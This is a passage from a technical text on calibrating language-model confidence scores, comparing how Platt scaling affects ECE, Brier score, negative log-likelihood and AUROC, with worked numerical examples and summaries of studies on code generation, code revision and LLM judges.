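ECE can also fall while the Brier score rises. Suppose every confidence is off by 0.05, so ECE is 0.05 and the reliability term of the Brier score is 0.05² = 0.0025. If a correction removes the error on nine-tenths of the answers but increases it to 0.20 on the remaining tenth, ECE falls to 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. The reliability term rises to 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.004, so the Brier score rises by 0.0015.

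Platt scaling can do this when a small group in the fit split is unrepresentative. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the answers it rates 0.75 and on 50% of those it rates 0.55, with nine times as many answers at the higher level. The fit split has 180 answers at 0.75, of which 126 are correct, and 20 at 0.55, of which only 6 are correct. (With a true accuracy of 50%, six or fewer out of 20 has a probability of about 6%.)

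With a fitted slope of 1.89 and an intercept of −1.23, Platt scaling turns a confidence of 0.75 into 0.70, which is exactly right, and 0.55 into 0.30, which is far too low. On new answers in the same proportions, ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.02 while the Brier score rises from 0.2165 to 0.2180. Always stating the base rate of 0.68 would score 0.2176, slightly worse than the original confidences but slightly better than the corrected ones.

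Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leaves the original confidences unchanged. Because these values are always available to the fit, fitting can't raise the NLL on the fit split, but it can raise the Brier score there or either score on new answers.

### Fewer bins, lower ECE

A small Platt slope squeezes confidences into a narrow range, so they fill fewer bins. This reduces the ECE that comes from sampling noise and lets more calibration errors cancel within a bin, so the measured ECE falls even if calibration is no better. For a perfectly calibrated model, reducing the number of equally filled bins from eight to two cuts the expected ECE in half.

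This narrowing can therefore account for part of the fall in ECE after Platt scaling. It does not lower the Brier score in the same way, because the Brier score is computed without bins.

### Rescaled confidence on code

In a 2024 study of GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now long out of date, Spiess and colleagues found widespread collapse. The models wrote short functions, completed single lines of code and repaired bugs. The researchers fitted and scored Platt scaling on each data set using five-fold cross-validation.

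Average ECE across all models, tasks and confidence signals fell from 0.32 to 0.03. Among signals with a skill score of at least 0.05, it fell from 0.38 to 0.05. These informative signals ended with a higher ECE than the overall average because the collapsed signals pulled that average down.

The results for GPT-3.5 on 1,988 line completions show that the size of an improvement can mean little. A completion counted as correct if it passed the project's tests, and 33% did.

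| Confidence signal | Brier score, before → after | Skill score, before → after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.43 → 0.22 | −0.92 → 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Length of the code | 0.44 → 0.22 | −0.99 → 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Average token probability | 0.41 → 0.20 | −0.87 → 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.23 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.07 | 0.67 |

Code length, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was included as a baseline and was never meant as a probability. Platt scaling halved the Brier scores of both code length and the model's stated confidence, but neither ended up better than always predicting the base rate. The Brier score of the product of token probabilities improved by only 0.02 but was still better than the other two after scaling.

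Spiess and colleagues use the term "bucket collapse" when all the answers end up in one bin at the base rate. They left out the rescaled ECE wherever the skill score was below 0.05, so that readers wouldn't mistake a collapsed signal for a well-calibrated one.

Their claim that rescaling did not improve the skill score for any signal on program repair is slightly too strong. Many skill scores rose from far below zero to about zero, and on 3,000 single-line bugs the two token-probability signals from Codex reached 0.05. On a second set of 120 bugs, rescaled skill scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.05, but these values are hard to distinguish from zero with so few bugs.

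Adding similar labelled examples to the prompt improved the skill score more than Platt scaling did. When GPT-3.5 judged whether its own line completion was correct, the probability it gave to "true" had a skill score of −0.15 before scaling and 0.00 after. The researchers then added five earlier completions to the prompt, each labelled as correct or incorrect. With randomly chosen examples, the score after scaling was still 0.00. With examples similar to the new completion, it was 0.08 before scaling and 0.15 after.

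Platt scaling alone can't usefully separate good answers from bad ones when their raw confidences are nearly equal. In a code-summary example from Virk and colleagues, a model gave a raw confidence of 0.82 to a summary close to the developer's own and 0.81 to one that was not. Their method, which combines examples in the prompt with rescaling, changed these to 0.87 and 0.42. A Platt map would need a slope of about 34 to separate the two scores that far, and would push nearly every other confidence toward 0 or 1.

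### Whole-answer and minimum-token confidence

The poor results on program repair led Lin, Liu and colleagues to look for a better signal in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026). When a model revises code, it mostly copies existing code and gives the copied tokens probabilities close to 1, so the average token probability over the whole revision is close to 1 whether or not the edit is right. The researchers proposed using the lowest token probability in the revision instead, because one wrong token can break the code.

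One study tested 14 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on fixing bugs, fixing security vulnerabilities and revising code after a reviewer's comment. For bug fixing, each Platt map was fitted on 1,917 bugs and evaluated on 777 others.

When only an exact match with the reference fix counted as correct, three of the 14 models had all their confidence scores in a single bin with the *sequence-level* signal (the geometric mean of all token probabilities). The table shows the six of the other 11 models for which this signal had a lower ECE than the minimum token probability. The skill scores are calculated from the published accuracies and rounded Brier scores, so they could be off by up to about 0.03.

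| Model | Accuracy | Sequence-level: ECE | Brier | Skill | Minimum token: ECE | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-70B | 40.5% | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.6% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27.9% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32.8% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
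| DeepSeek-LLM-67B | 35.3% | 0.06 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 30.5% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The minimum token probability had the better Brier score for all eleven models, but choosing by ECE would select the wrong signal for six of them.

Some of the difference in ECE is probably noise. For all six models, the sequence-level confidences fell into two of the ten bins and the minimum-token confidences fell into seven or eight. With 777 answers and 32.8% accuracy, the figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of up to 0.02 with two bins and up to 0.04 with eight. That difference could account for most of the gap between 0.02 and 0.05.

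#### A collapse caused by the fitting

A signal can be informative even when it collapses to one bin. On the code-review task, the sequence-level signals ranked correct revisions above incorrect ones at least as well as the minimum token probability did, and usually better. Yet for exact matches, the geometric mean collapsed to one bin in six of the 14 models, and the ordinary average in nine.

The likely cause is that Lin and colleagues fitted the map using the raw probability as input instead of its logit and added an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by adding a multiple of the squared weight to the loss. Average token probabilities differ very little between correct and incorrect revisions, so the map needs a very large weight to separate them.

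For example, suppose an average of 0.97 should become 0.30 and an average of 0.99 should become 0.50. The logits of 0.30 and 0.50 differ by 0.85, so a map on raw probabilities needs a weight of 0.85 / 0.02, or about 42. If the penalty is half the squared weight, a common default, it adds about 900 to the summed loss. Giving all 1,917 fitting examples the base rate would produce a total loss of only about 1,200, so the optimizer keeps the weight small and nearly every example gets the base rate.

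On the logit scale, 0.97 and 0.99 are 1.12 apart, so the required slope is only 0.76 and the same penalty adds about 0.3. Igoe and colleagues avoided the problem by using logits and making the penalty negligible. Measuring AUROC before fitting would reveal this failure. If the signal has an AUROC of 0.7 and the scaled confidences still collapse, the likely cause is the fitting, not the signal.

#### What a narrow range costs

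Lin and colleagues also looked at what happens when developers accept only revisions above a chosen confidence. With CodeLlama-70B, whose bug fixes matched the reference 40.5% of the time, no sequence-level confidence was above 0.44, so a developer who wanted only fixes with at least a 60% chance of being right would get none. Using the minimum token probability and a separate map for each cluster of similar examples made thresholds up to 0.73 usable.

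### A stated score and a probe compared

In November 2026, Alves and Vermeersch fitted a Platt map for each confidence signal, using ten-fold cross-validation on 10,705 answers. Before scaling, the stated number had one of the lowest ECEs and the probe had one of the highest.

The fourth column gives the highest skill score that rescaling could reach, calculated from the resolution term and the base rate. The last column gives the share of answers a system could accept while keeping accepted answers at least 95% accurate.

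| Confidence signal | ECE, before → after | Brier score, before → after | Highest skill | Share accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.22 → 0.006 | 0.16 → 0.09 | 0.42 | 62.1% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.10 | 0.33 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.2% |
| Judging call | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.5% |
| Stated number | 0.07 → 0.009 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.0% |

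Platt scaling cut the ECE of the model's stated confidence by almost 90%, but the Brier score stayed at 0.15 to two decimals. The stated confidence had only small calibration errors to correct, and it did not separate correct answers from incorrect ones well. The probe had large calibration errors but separated the answers well, so after scaling its ECE was about the same as the stated confidence's and its Brier score was much better.

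On ECE, the probe ranked well below the stated number before rescaling and almost level with it afterwards. Neither comparison shows how many answers a company could accept using each measure of confidence. At a target of 90% accuracy, it could accept 85.5% of answers using the probe and none using the stated number. At a stricter target, it could still accept 62% using the probe. Platt scaling leaves these shares unchanged.

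These numbers may not generalise far, because all the answers came from one small model, Gemma-2-2b-it, and 98.5% of them were to questions from one data set. The probe was trained on about 75,000 labelled answers, mostly to questions of the same kind, while the stated number, the judging call, token probabilities and Laya had no such training. On the 164 answers from the other data set, the probe's AUROC was 0.62 and the judging call's was 0.66, but the intervals are too wide to tell which was better. Both authors work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study and has not released the code.

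*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern, with less extreme numbers, when comparing stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and a signal from inside the model. The researchers had predicted that agreement would have the lowest ECE and stated confidence the highest. Instead, the ECEs were 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the internal signal and 0.036 for stated confidence, with no significant difference between the best and the worst. Agreement nevertheless had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, though part of this gap could arise because the pooled results covered somewhat different questions for each signal.

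### What to report with ECE

The worked examples show how other measures separate cases that look alike by ECE:

| Example | ECE, before → after | Brier score, before → after | Skill score, before → after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, even errors (0.98 and 0.58) | 0.08 → 0 | 0.1764 → 0.1700 | 0.16 → 0.19 | 0.74 |
| No signal (0.95 and 0.85) | 0.50 → 0 | 0.4925 → 0.2400 | −1.05 → 0 | 0.50 |
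| A few large errors (0.75 and 0.55) | 0.05 → 0.02 | 0.2165 → 0.2180 | 0.005 → −0.002 | 0.54 |

Reports should give the Brier score before and after rescaling, with an uncertainty interval for the difference. A rise suggests that Platt scaling has made some confidences worse. The Brier skill score also compares the result with the base rate, which matters most when models or tasks differ in accuracy.

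AUROC measures whether there is a signal to rescale. Spiess and colleagues found that, across tasks and signals for GPT-3.5, AUROC was closely related to the skill score after Platt scaling but only loosely related to the rescaled ECE. A single pooled AUROC can hide a lot of variation between sets of questions, so reporting it for each set is useful. For the correctness-predicting model that Hayes and colleagues trained, AUROC ranged from 0.616 on the very hard exam HLE to 0.995 on LiveBench, and answer accuracy on each benchmark did not explain the differences.

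AUROC isn't enough by itself either. When GPT-3.5 judged whether functions it had written were correct, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 both before and after Platt scaling, but ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.11 and the skill score rose from −0.47 to 0.12. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because a ranking doesn't give the chance that a particular answer is right. That claim seems too strong for systems that send the least certain answers to a person, since the ranking determines which answers those are.

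A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, and perfectly calibrated bins lie on the diagonal. It can show a few large errors that ECE averages away. It should also show the number of answers in each bin, because without those counts a collapsed signal, which appears as a single point on the diagonal, can look like a perfect result. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* proposes an extended diagram that shows calibration and overall prediction error together. It also shows that trivial recalibration methods can look state-of-the-art when papers report calibration alone. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the Brier score and AUROC for the same reason.

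Recalibration can worsen measures that use a fixed threshold even when it improves strictly proper scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recalibrated ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, with a method similar to Platt scaling. All the strictly proper scores improved. Sensitivity, the share of malignant tumours above the threshold, rose, while specificity, the share of benign tumours below it, fell. Several measures that combine the two got much worse. Recalibration left the ranking of patients unchanged but moved their probabilities relative to the threshold. A team that tracks accuracy above 0.5 confidence could similarly conclude that Platt scaling had damaged a model when only the threshold needed to change.

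### Uses of calibration without discrimination

A confidence that always equals the base rate can still be useful. If a model gives 10,000 answers at a calibrated 0.70, its user should expect about 3,000 errors and can plan to review and correct them. With a raw confidence of 0.95, the user would plan for 500 errors.

Platt scaling can also prevent a bad decision about whether to use the model at all. Suppose each correct answer saves $2 and each incorrect one costs $8, so an answer is worth using only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.95 for every answer, the expected gain appears to be $1.50 per answer. But if its true accuracy is 70%, accepting every answer loses an average of $1 per answer. If Platt scaling moves every confidence to about 0.70, the user would reject all the answers, which is better than accepting them all.

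The same applies when a task needs several correct answers in a row. If errors are independent, three answers at 0.95 would all be right 86% of the time, compared with only 34% for three answers at 0.70.

In these uses, however, Platt scaling adds nothing to measuring accuracy directly. The user could grade the same labelled answers, find that 70% are correct and ignore the model's confidence. A skill score near zero means that the individual confidences don't help to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so they aren't worth collecting.

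## Effects on negative log-likelihood

Platt scaling often lowers negative log-likelihood (NLL) by a much larger fraction than the Brier score. The difference comes mainly from wrong answers with confidence close to 1. Their squared error can't exceed 1, but their NLL has no upper limit:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | NLL (nats) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
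| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.998 |
| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 1.000 |

Each extra nine adds about 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of 10, while the squared error barely changes after the second nine.

Suppose a model states 0.99 for every answer and 80% of its answers are correct. Platt scaling moves every confidence to 0.80:

| Measure | At 0.99 | At 0.80 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.929 | 0.500 | 46% |
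| Brier score | 0.196 | 0.160 | 18% |

Wrong answers account for 99% of the original NLL. The correction raises the loss on each correct answer from 0.01 to 0.22 nats and lowers the loss on each wrong answer from 4.61 to 1.61 nats. NLL falls by 46% overall, but the corrected confidence is just the base rate, so the fall doesn't mean confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

A few confident errors can also make the raw NLL very noisy. If a model assigns 0.999 confidence to every answer and 3% of them are wrong, its expected NLL is 0.21. On 200 answers the standard error is 0.08, because the result depends on whether the sample contains four wrong answers or eight.

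### Stated confidence of exactly 1

Many prompts let a model report certainty. For example, the prompt that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use defines 100 as certain. They score the results with the Brier score, which stays finite at a confidence of 1. With NLL, a single wrong answer given with a confidence of 1 makes the average infinite.

Researchers avoid this by clipping, which they need anyway before taking logits. *DirEAG* (2026), for instance, applies a Platt-style map to confidences from prompts that range from cautious to highly confident, and clips them first. But the clipping limit then determines much of the raw NLL. Suppose a model states 1 for every answer and 20% are wrong:

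| Upper limit | NLL before scaling | NLL after scaling to 0.80 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 46% |
| 0.999 | 1.38 | 0.50 | 64% |
| 0.999999 | 2.76 | 0.50 | 82% |

The model's answers and the corrected confidences are the same in all three rows. Only the negative log-likelihood before scaling changes, so a researcher could make Platt scaling look better by choosing a limit closer to 1. The Brier score falls from about 0.20 to 0.16 in every row.

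A paper that reports a reduction in NLL should state its clipping limits and use the same ones before and after scaling. It should also give the number of wrong answers at exactly 1 and of correct answers at exactly 0, so that readers can recalculate the raw NLL for another limit. The NLL of always stating the base rate is a useful reference because it doesn't depend on clipping. Here it is 0.50, so the entire apparent gain comes from replacing certainty with the average accuracy.

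### What the fit guarantees

Platt scaling can leave the confidences unchanged, so the map that minimizes NLL on the answers used to fit it can't have a higher NLL on those answers than the original confidences. The same holds for the whole population of answers if the map is fitted on that population. A slope of 0 gives every answer the same confidence, so the fitted map's NLL also can't be higher than the NLL from assigning every answer the base rate of correct answers.

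This guarantee requires an unpenalised fit to the ordinary labels, with logits as input and the same clipping throughout. If the inputs are raw probabilities, the guarantee no longer holds relative to the original confidences, because no slope and intercept leave them all unchanged. A penalty on the slope or Platt's smoothed targets can also move the solution slightly away from the lowest NLL. A fixed slope, such as the √3 that *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested, has no guarantee.

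Neither ECE nor the Brier score has this guarantee, even on the fitted answers. Suppose a model judges proposed answers and uses four confidence levels equally often. It is well calibrated in the middle but overconfident at the extremes:

| Original confidence | Accuracy | After fitting by NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.980 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.617 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.383 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.020 |

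Platt scaling with a fitted slope of 0.56 and an intercept of 0 lowers NLL from 0.410 to 0.381, but raises the Brier score from 0.1200 to 0.1230 and ECE from 0.015 to 0.046. At a confidence of 0.999, errors are 30 times as common as that confidence implies. A single slope can't both correct this and keep the middle confidence levels accurate, and correcting it lowers NLL more.

*Clustered Calibration* (2025) gives another example of NLL and ECE moving in opposite directions, using a correction that can treat groups differently. Every prediction starts at 0.5, although the true rate is 0.7 in one half of the data and 0.3 in the other. Moving the predictions to 0.6 and 0.4 makes them more informative and lowers NLL from 0.693 to 0.632, but raises ECE from 0 to 0.1. ECE was 0 at first because the original predictions matched the average rate across the two halves.

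The guarantee does not extend to new answers when the map is fitted to a small sample. Suppose a model always states 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Its NLL is 0.325. In a sample of 20 answers, there is a 12% chance that all are correct. If they are, fitting to ordinary labels pushes the corrected confidence towards 1, and with clipping at 0.999999 the NLL on new answers rises to 1.38. Platt's smoothed targets would give a confidence of 0.955 and an NLL of 0.351, only slightly worse than no correction.

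### Fitting by squared error

Some researchers choose the slope and intercept by minimising squared error instead of NLL. With NLL, the errors q − y must sum to zero, both on their own and when multiplied by the logit. With squared error, each term has an extra factor of q(1 − q):

sum of q(1 − q) · (q − y) = 0

sum of logit(p) · q(1 − q) · (q − y) = 0

This factor is 0.25 at a corrected confidence of 0.5, but only about 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. A wrong answer at 0.999 therefore has about a thousandth of the influence it has when fitting by NLL. The average corrected confidence also no longer has to equal the base rate.

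In the four-level example, minimizing squared error gives a slope of 0.99, which barely changes the probabilities. The middle levels stay accurate, but answers at 0.999 remain overconfident, and NLL falls only from 0.410 to 0.409. The better fit depends on the use. A system that acts automatically above 0.99 needs accurate probabilities in that range, while one with a threshold near 0.7 would do better with the squared-error fit.

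If the true relationship between confidence and accuracy is a Platt curve, the two methods both find it with enough data, because both scores are strictly proper. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proves that the confidence with the lowest expected Brier score is the true probability of being correct. The methods also agree when the data contain only two confidence levels and each level includes both right and wrong answers, since a Platt map can then match both accuracies exactly. They usually give similar curves when all the corrected confidences lie between about 0.3 and 0.7, because q(1 − q) only varies between 0.21 and 0.25 in that range.

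Using squared error also makes the fitting problem non-convex, so an optimiser can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. But with logits as input, the best squared-error fit can't raise the Brier score on the answers used for fitting.

In *Influences on LLM Calibration* (January 2025), Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied 12 open models on four question-answering data sets and fitted Platt scaling by squared error. They used the raw probability as input, which removes the guarantee for the Brier score too. Platt scaling improved the models' own sequence probabilities but did not reliably help the confidences from a separate model trained to predict correctness. The raw-probability input may be part of the reason, since it distorts confidences that are already well calibrated. The researchers measured ECE, the Brier score and how well confidence selects accurate answers, but not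 NLL, so their results don't show how the squared-error fit affected the most confident mistakes.

### Three quantities called NLL

Platt scaling minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correctness label, which measures how well a confidence predicts whether an answer is right. Language-model papers also use the term for the NLL of an answer's tokens, which measures how probable the text is under the model.

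Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.70. The average token NLL is 0.184. Alves and Vermeersch's token score is e raised to the negative of this average, which gives a confidence of 0.83. If the answer is correct, its correctness NLL is also 0.184. If it is wrong, its correctness NLL is 1.78, but its average token NLL is still 0.184. Platt scaling changes the confidence and therefore the correctness NLL, but it doesn't change the token probabilities, so the token NLL stays the same.

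Hao and colleagues derive the input to their Platt map from token scores, but they fit the map by minimising the NLL of the pass-or-fail label.

On multiple-choice questions, NLL can also mean the negative log of the probability given to the correct option, as in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026). If a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, it chooses A. If B is correct, the NLL of the correct option is −ln(0.30) = 1.20, while the correctness NLL of the chosen answer is −ln(1 − 0.60) = 0.92. The two are equal only when the chosen answer is right or when there are just two options.

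### Measured changes

Few language-model studies from 2025 and 2026 report correctness NLL before and after Platt scaling on held-out answers, even though many fit the scaling by minimising it. Alves and Vermeersch fitted by maximum likelihood, which minimises NLL, but reported ECE and the Brier score. Hao and colleagues noted that fitting by NLL tends to reduce ECE, and reported only ECE before and after scaling. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) used Platt scaling to turn the variation among a model's sampled answers into a probability of error, then trained the model to state that probability. They also fitted by NLL, but evaluated the trained model with ECE and two ranking measures.

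*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, September 2026) is an exception because it reports correctness NLL, under the name log loss. Eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters acted as judges. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and an answer from another small model, and stated how correct that answer was on a scale from 0 to 1. There were 40 questions from each of eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarisation. Afrin and Shihab clipped confidences at 0.000001 and 0.999999 and required the Platt slope to be non-negative.

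Each correction was fitted on either 24 labelled answers from another domain or 16 from the same domain, then tested on 24 separate answers. The table gives the average change from the raw confidences over 448 combinations of judge and domains, first for answers written by a Qwen model and then for those written by a Llama model.

| Correction | Qwen answers: log loss | Qwen answers: Brier | Llama answers: log loss | Llama answers: Brier |
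|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt, other domain | −2.56 | −0.052 | −1.94 | −0.058 |
| Platt, same domain | −2.32 | −0.136 | −2.47 | −0.102 |
| Temperature, other domain | −3.87 | −0.147 | −3.76 | −0.143 |
| Temperature, same domain | −3.90 | −0.171 | −3.78 | −0.155 |

For the Qwen answers, Platt maps fitted on another domain clearly lowered negative log-likelihood (95% interval for the change: −3.75 to −1.51). The interval for the change in Brier score was −0.149 to +0.005, so that improvement could be due to chance. ECE fell only slightly, from 0.393 to 0.371. The corrected confidences were still badly calibrated, but fewer of the wrong ones were close to 0 or 1.

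Always stating a confidence of 0.5 would have reduced log loss more than either Platt map did. Temperature scaling lowered log loss by 3.90, so the raw log loss must have been at least that high. A constant 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69, a reduction of at least 3.2. It would also have beaten both maps on the Brier score, which averaged 0.414 before correction. The large reductions in log loss mostly reflect the heavy penalties that the loose clipping limit allowed for the judges' near-certain mistakes. With limits of 0.001 and 0.999, the maximum penalty for a mistake would have been half as large.

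Temperature scaling did better than Platt scaling with the same 16 labels, although it is a special case of Platt scaling. Platt scaling's extra intercept can only help on the fitted answers, but it can do harm on new ones, especially if the fitted sample is almost entirely right or wrong. For example, if all 16 answers are wrong, Platt scaling without smoothed targets pushes every confidence towards 0, and each correct answer in the test set can then have a loss of up to 13.8 nats. Temperature scaling limits this harm because it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Such lopsided samples probably explain much of the difference, since the researchers attribute the near-zero slopes in 20.3% of the Platt maps from other domains to extreme accuracies in the small samples.

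The judges were given the reference answer, so their task was easier than rating their own answers without it. The study is therefore better evidence about clipping and small samples than about how much Platt scaling lowers NLL for answer confidence in general.

Published calibration errors give a rough idea of the gains elsewhere. For any accuracy a and confidence p, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

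D(a, p) ≥ 2(a − p)²

The NLL reliability term is therefore at least twice the Brier reliability term. The stated confidences that Hayes and colleagues tested had an ECE of 0.299, so miscalibration added at least 2 × 0.299², or 0.179 nats, to their NLL. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.034, so it probably lowered NLL by about 0.179 nats or more. The stated number in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment had a Brier reliability term of 0.006, so the same bound is only 0.012 nats.

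## Why the map must be fitted and evaluated on different answers

Platt scaling fits a slope and intercept by minimizing NLL on one set of answers. The fitted values reflect both the real relationship between confidence and accuracy and chance patterns in that set, so the map scores better on those answers than on new ones. Because the map has only two parameters, the difference is often tiny, but it becomes large when the fitting set is small, when the same questions appear in both the fitting and evaluation sets, or when researchers use the evaluation answers to make choices.

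### Errors that cancel by construction

Fitting makes the average confidence equal the accuracy on the fit split, whatever the labels are. To see why, write z = a · logit(p) + b, so that q = sigmoid(z). The loss on one answer is

−y · ln(q) − (1 − y) · ln(1 − q)

The derivative of the sigmoid is q(1 − q), so the derivative of this loss with respect to z is

−y(1 − q) + (1 − y)q = q − y

A small increase in b raises z by the same amount for every answer. A small increase in a raises z by logit(p) times as much. At the minimum, neither change can lower the total loss, which gives the two fitting equations stated earlier:

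sum of (q − y) = 0

sum of logit(p) · (q − y) = 0

Fitting the intercept makes mean confidence equal accuracy on the fit split, even if the labels are replaced with coin flips, so a match there is not evidence that the two will match on new answers. The match is still a useful check on the software. If the two averages differ, the optimiser stopped early or the fit included something extra, such as a penalty or smoothed targets. For example, Khan and Misri's published code adds a tiny penalty that pulls the slope towards 1 and the intercept towards 0. With an intercept of −0.45, the errors then sum to 0.00045 instead of zero.

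When a model uses only two confidence levels, the equations make ECE on the fit split exactly zero. Let E₁ and E₂ be the total errors at the two levels. The first equation gives E₁ = −E₂. Because the logits differ, the second equation can then hold only if both errors are zero.

Suppose the map is fitted on 50 answers at each of two confidence levels, and the true accuracy is about 70% at both. ECE is 0 on the fit split, but the map's true calibration error is about 0.05, by the same calculation as for the noise floor. ECE measured on another 100 answers would average about 0.07, because those answers add their own noise.

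### When the slope runs away

Overfitting is most extreme when every correct answer in the fit split has higher confidence than every incorrect one. The slope then has no finite best value. Suppose a model gives seven correct answers at 0.90 confidence and three wrong answers at 0.80. For the table, we assume that the curve crosses 0.5 midway between these two confidence levels on the logit scale.

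| Slope | Corrected confidence at 0.90 and 0.80 | ECE | Brier score | NLL | Loss on a new wrong answer at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 0.9997 and 0.0003 | 0.0003 | below 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 23.1 |

As the slope grows, all three measures approach zero on the answers used for fitting, but the NLL of a new answer that is out of order rises by more than one nat per unit of slope, unless clipping caps it. At a slope of 20, one such answer among 100 would add 0.23 to the average NLL.

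In a small fitting set, every correct answer may have higher confidence than every incorrect one by luck, and the maximum-likelihood slope is then infinite. If confidence carries no information and no two answers have the same confidence, the chance of this perfect ordering is 1 in 120 for ten answers with seven correct, and 1 in 10 for five answers with three correct. A good confidence signal makes perfect orderings more common. Platt's smoothed targets keep the slope finite, as does a small penalty on its size.

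One group of answers in Khan and Misri's data was nearly separable. With a standard optimiser, the fitted slope reached 79,820 in absolute value. The calibration error on held-out answers, averaged over four groups of questions, was 0.139, hardly better than the 0.143 before correction. Limiting the size of each optimisation step reduced the error to 0.078.

### The usual size of the gap

When the answers are not separable, theory predicts how much better the map will score on the answers used to fit it than on new ones. In the simplest case, every answer has the same confidence, so fitting only estimates the accuracy. Let a be the true accuracy, â the accuracy on the n answers used for fitting, and H(a) the entropy of a, as in the NLL decomposition.

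Consider a one-parameter map that gives every answer the same confidence. Fitting it to n answers by minimizing NLL sets that confidence to â, the fraction of those answers that are correct. The mean NLL on the fit split is then H(â), where H is the binary entropy in nats. Because H is concave, random variation in â lowers the average of H(â) to about H(a) − 1/(2n), where a is the true accuracy. On new answers, the expected NLL is H(a) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a and â, which averages about 1/(2n). The expected NLL is therefore about 1/n nats higher on new answers than on the fit split.

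Each further parameter adds another 1/n, so for Platt scaling

expected NLL on new answers − expected NLL on fitted answers ≈ 2/n

The gap in negative log-likelihood between the fitted answers and new ones is 0.02 nats with 100 fitted answers and 0.002 with 1,000. Half of it arises because the slope and intercept are chosen to suit the fitted answers, which makes the loss on those answers too low. The other half, 1/n for n fitted answers, is the extra loss on new answers from estimating the slope and intercept instead of knowing their best values.

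The formula assumes that the fitted answers are independent, that new answers come from the same distribution, and that the fit has no penalty and a finite solution. It also assumes that a logistic curve is the right shape. If it isn't, the gap still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the constant is no longer exactly 2. The approximation is rough with only a few dozen answers.

A gap of 0.02 in NLL is too small to detect reliably by comparing two splits once. If a model is right 70% of the time and the map assigns each answer a confidence of 70%, the standard error of NLL is 0.039 on 100 answers and 0.055 for the difference between two such splits. The evaluation split would then have the lower NLL more than a third of the time, even though its expected NLL is 0.02 higher. If a map does as well on new answers as on fitted ones in one experiment, that result is therefore weak evidence that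 overfitting is absent.

The Brier score is also lower on the answers used for fitting than on new ones. At 70% accuracy, the expected gap is about 0.84/n, or 0.008 with 100 answers. ECE is affected most, because the errors in the fitted confidences shrink only with the square root of n. In the two-level example with 500 answers per level, the NLL gap is only 0.002, but ECE on the fit split is still zero when the true calibration error is about 0.016.

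### Measured on real answers

*PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (2024) treats the difference between ECE on the recalibration data and ECE on test data as a generalisation error, and looks for conditions that keep it small. Khan and Misri measured this difference on their four groups of 681, 270, 89 and 25 questions. The table gives the average of the four groups' ECEs, which was 0.143 before correction. In the cross-fitted columns, each answer's confidence comes from a map fitted on other answers.

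| Correction | Fitted and scored on the same answers | Cross-fitted, first random split | Cross-fitted, average of ten splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 |

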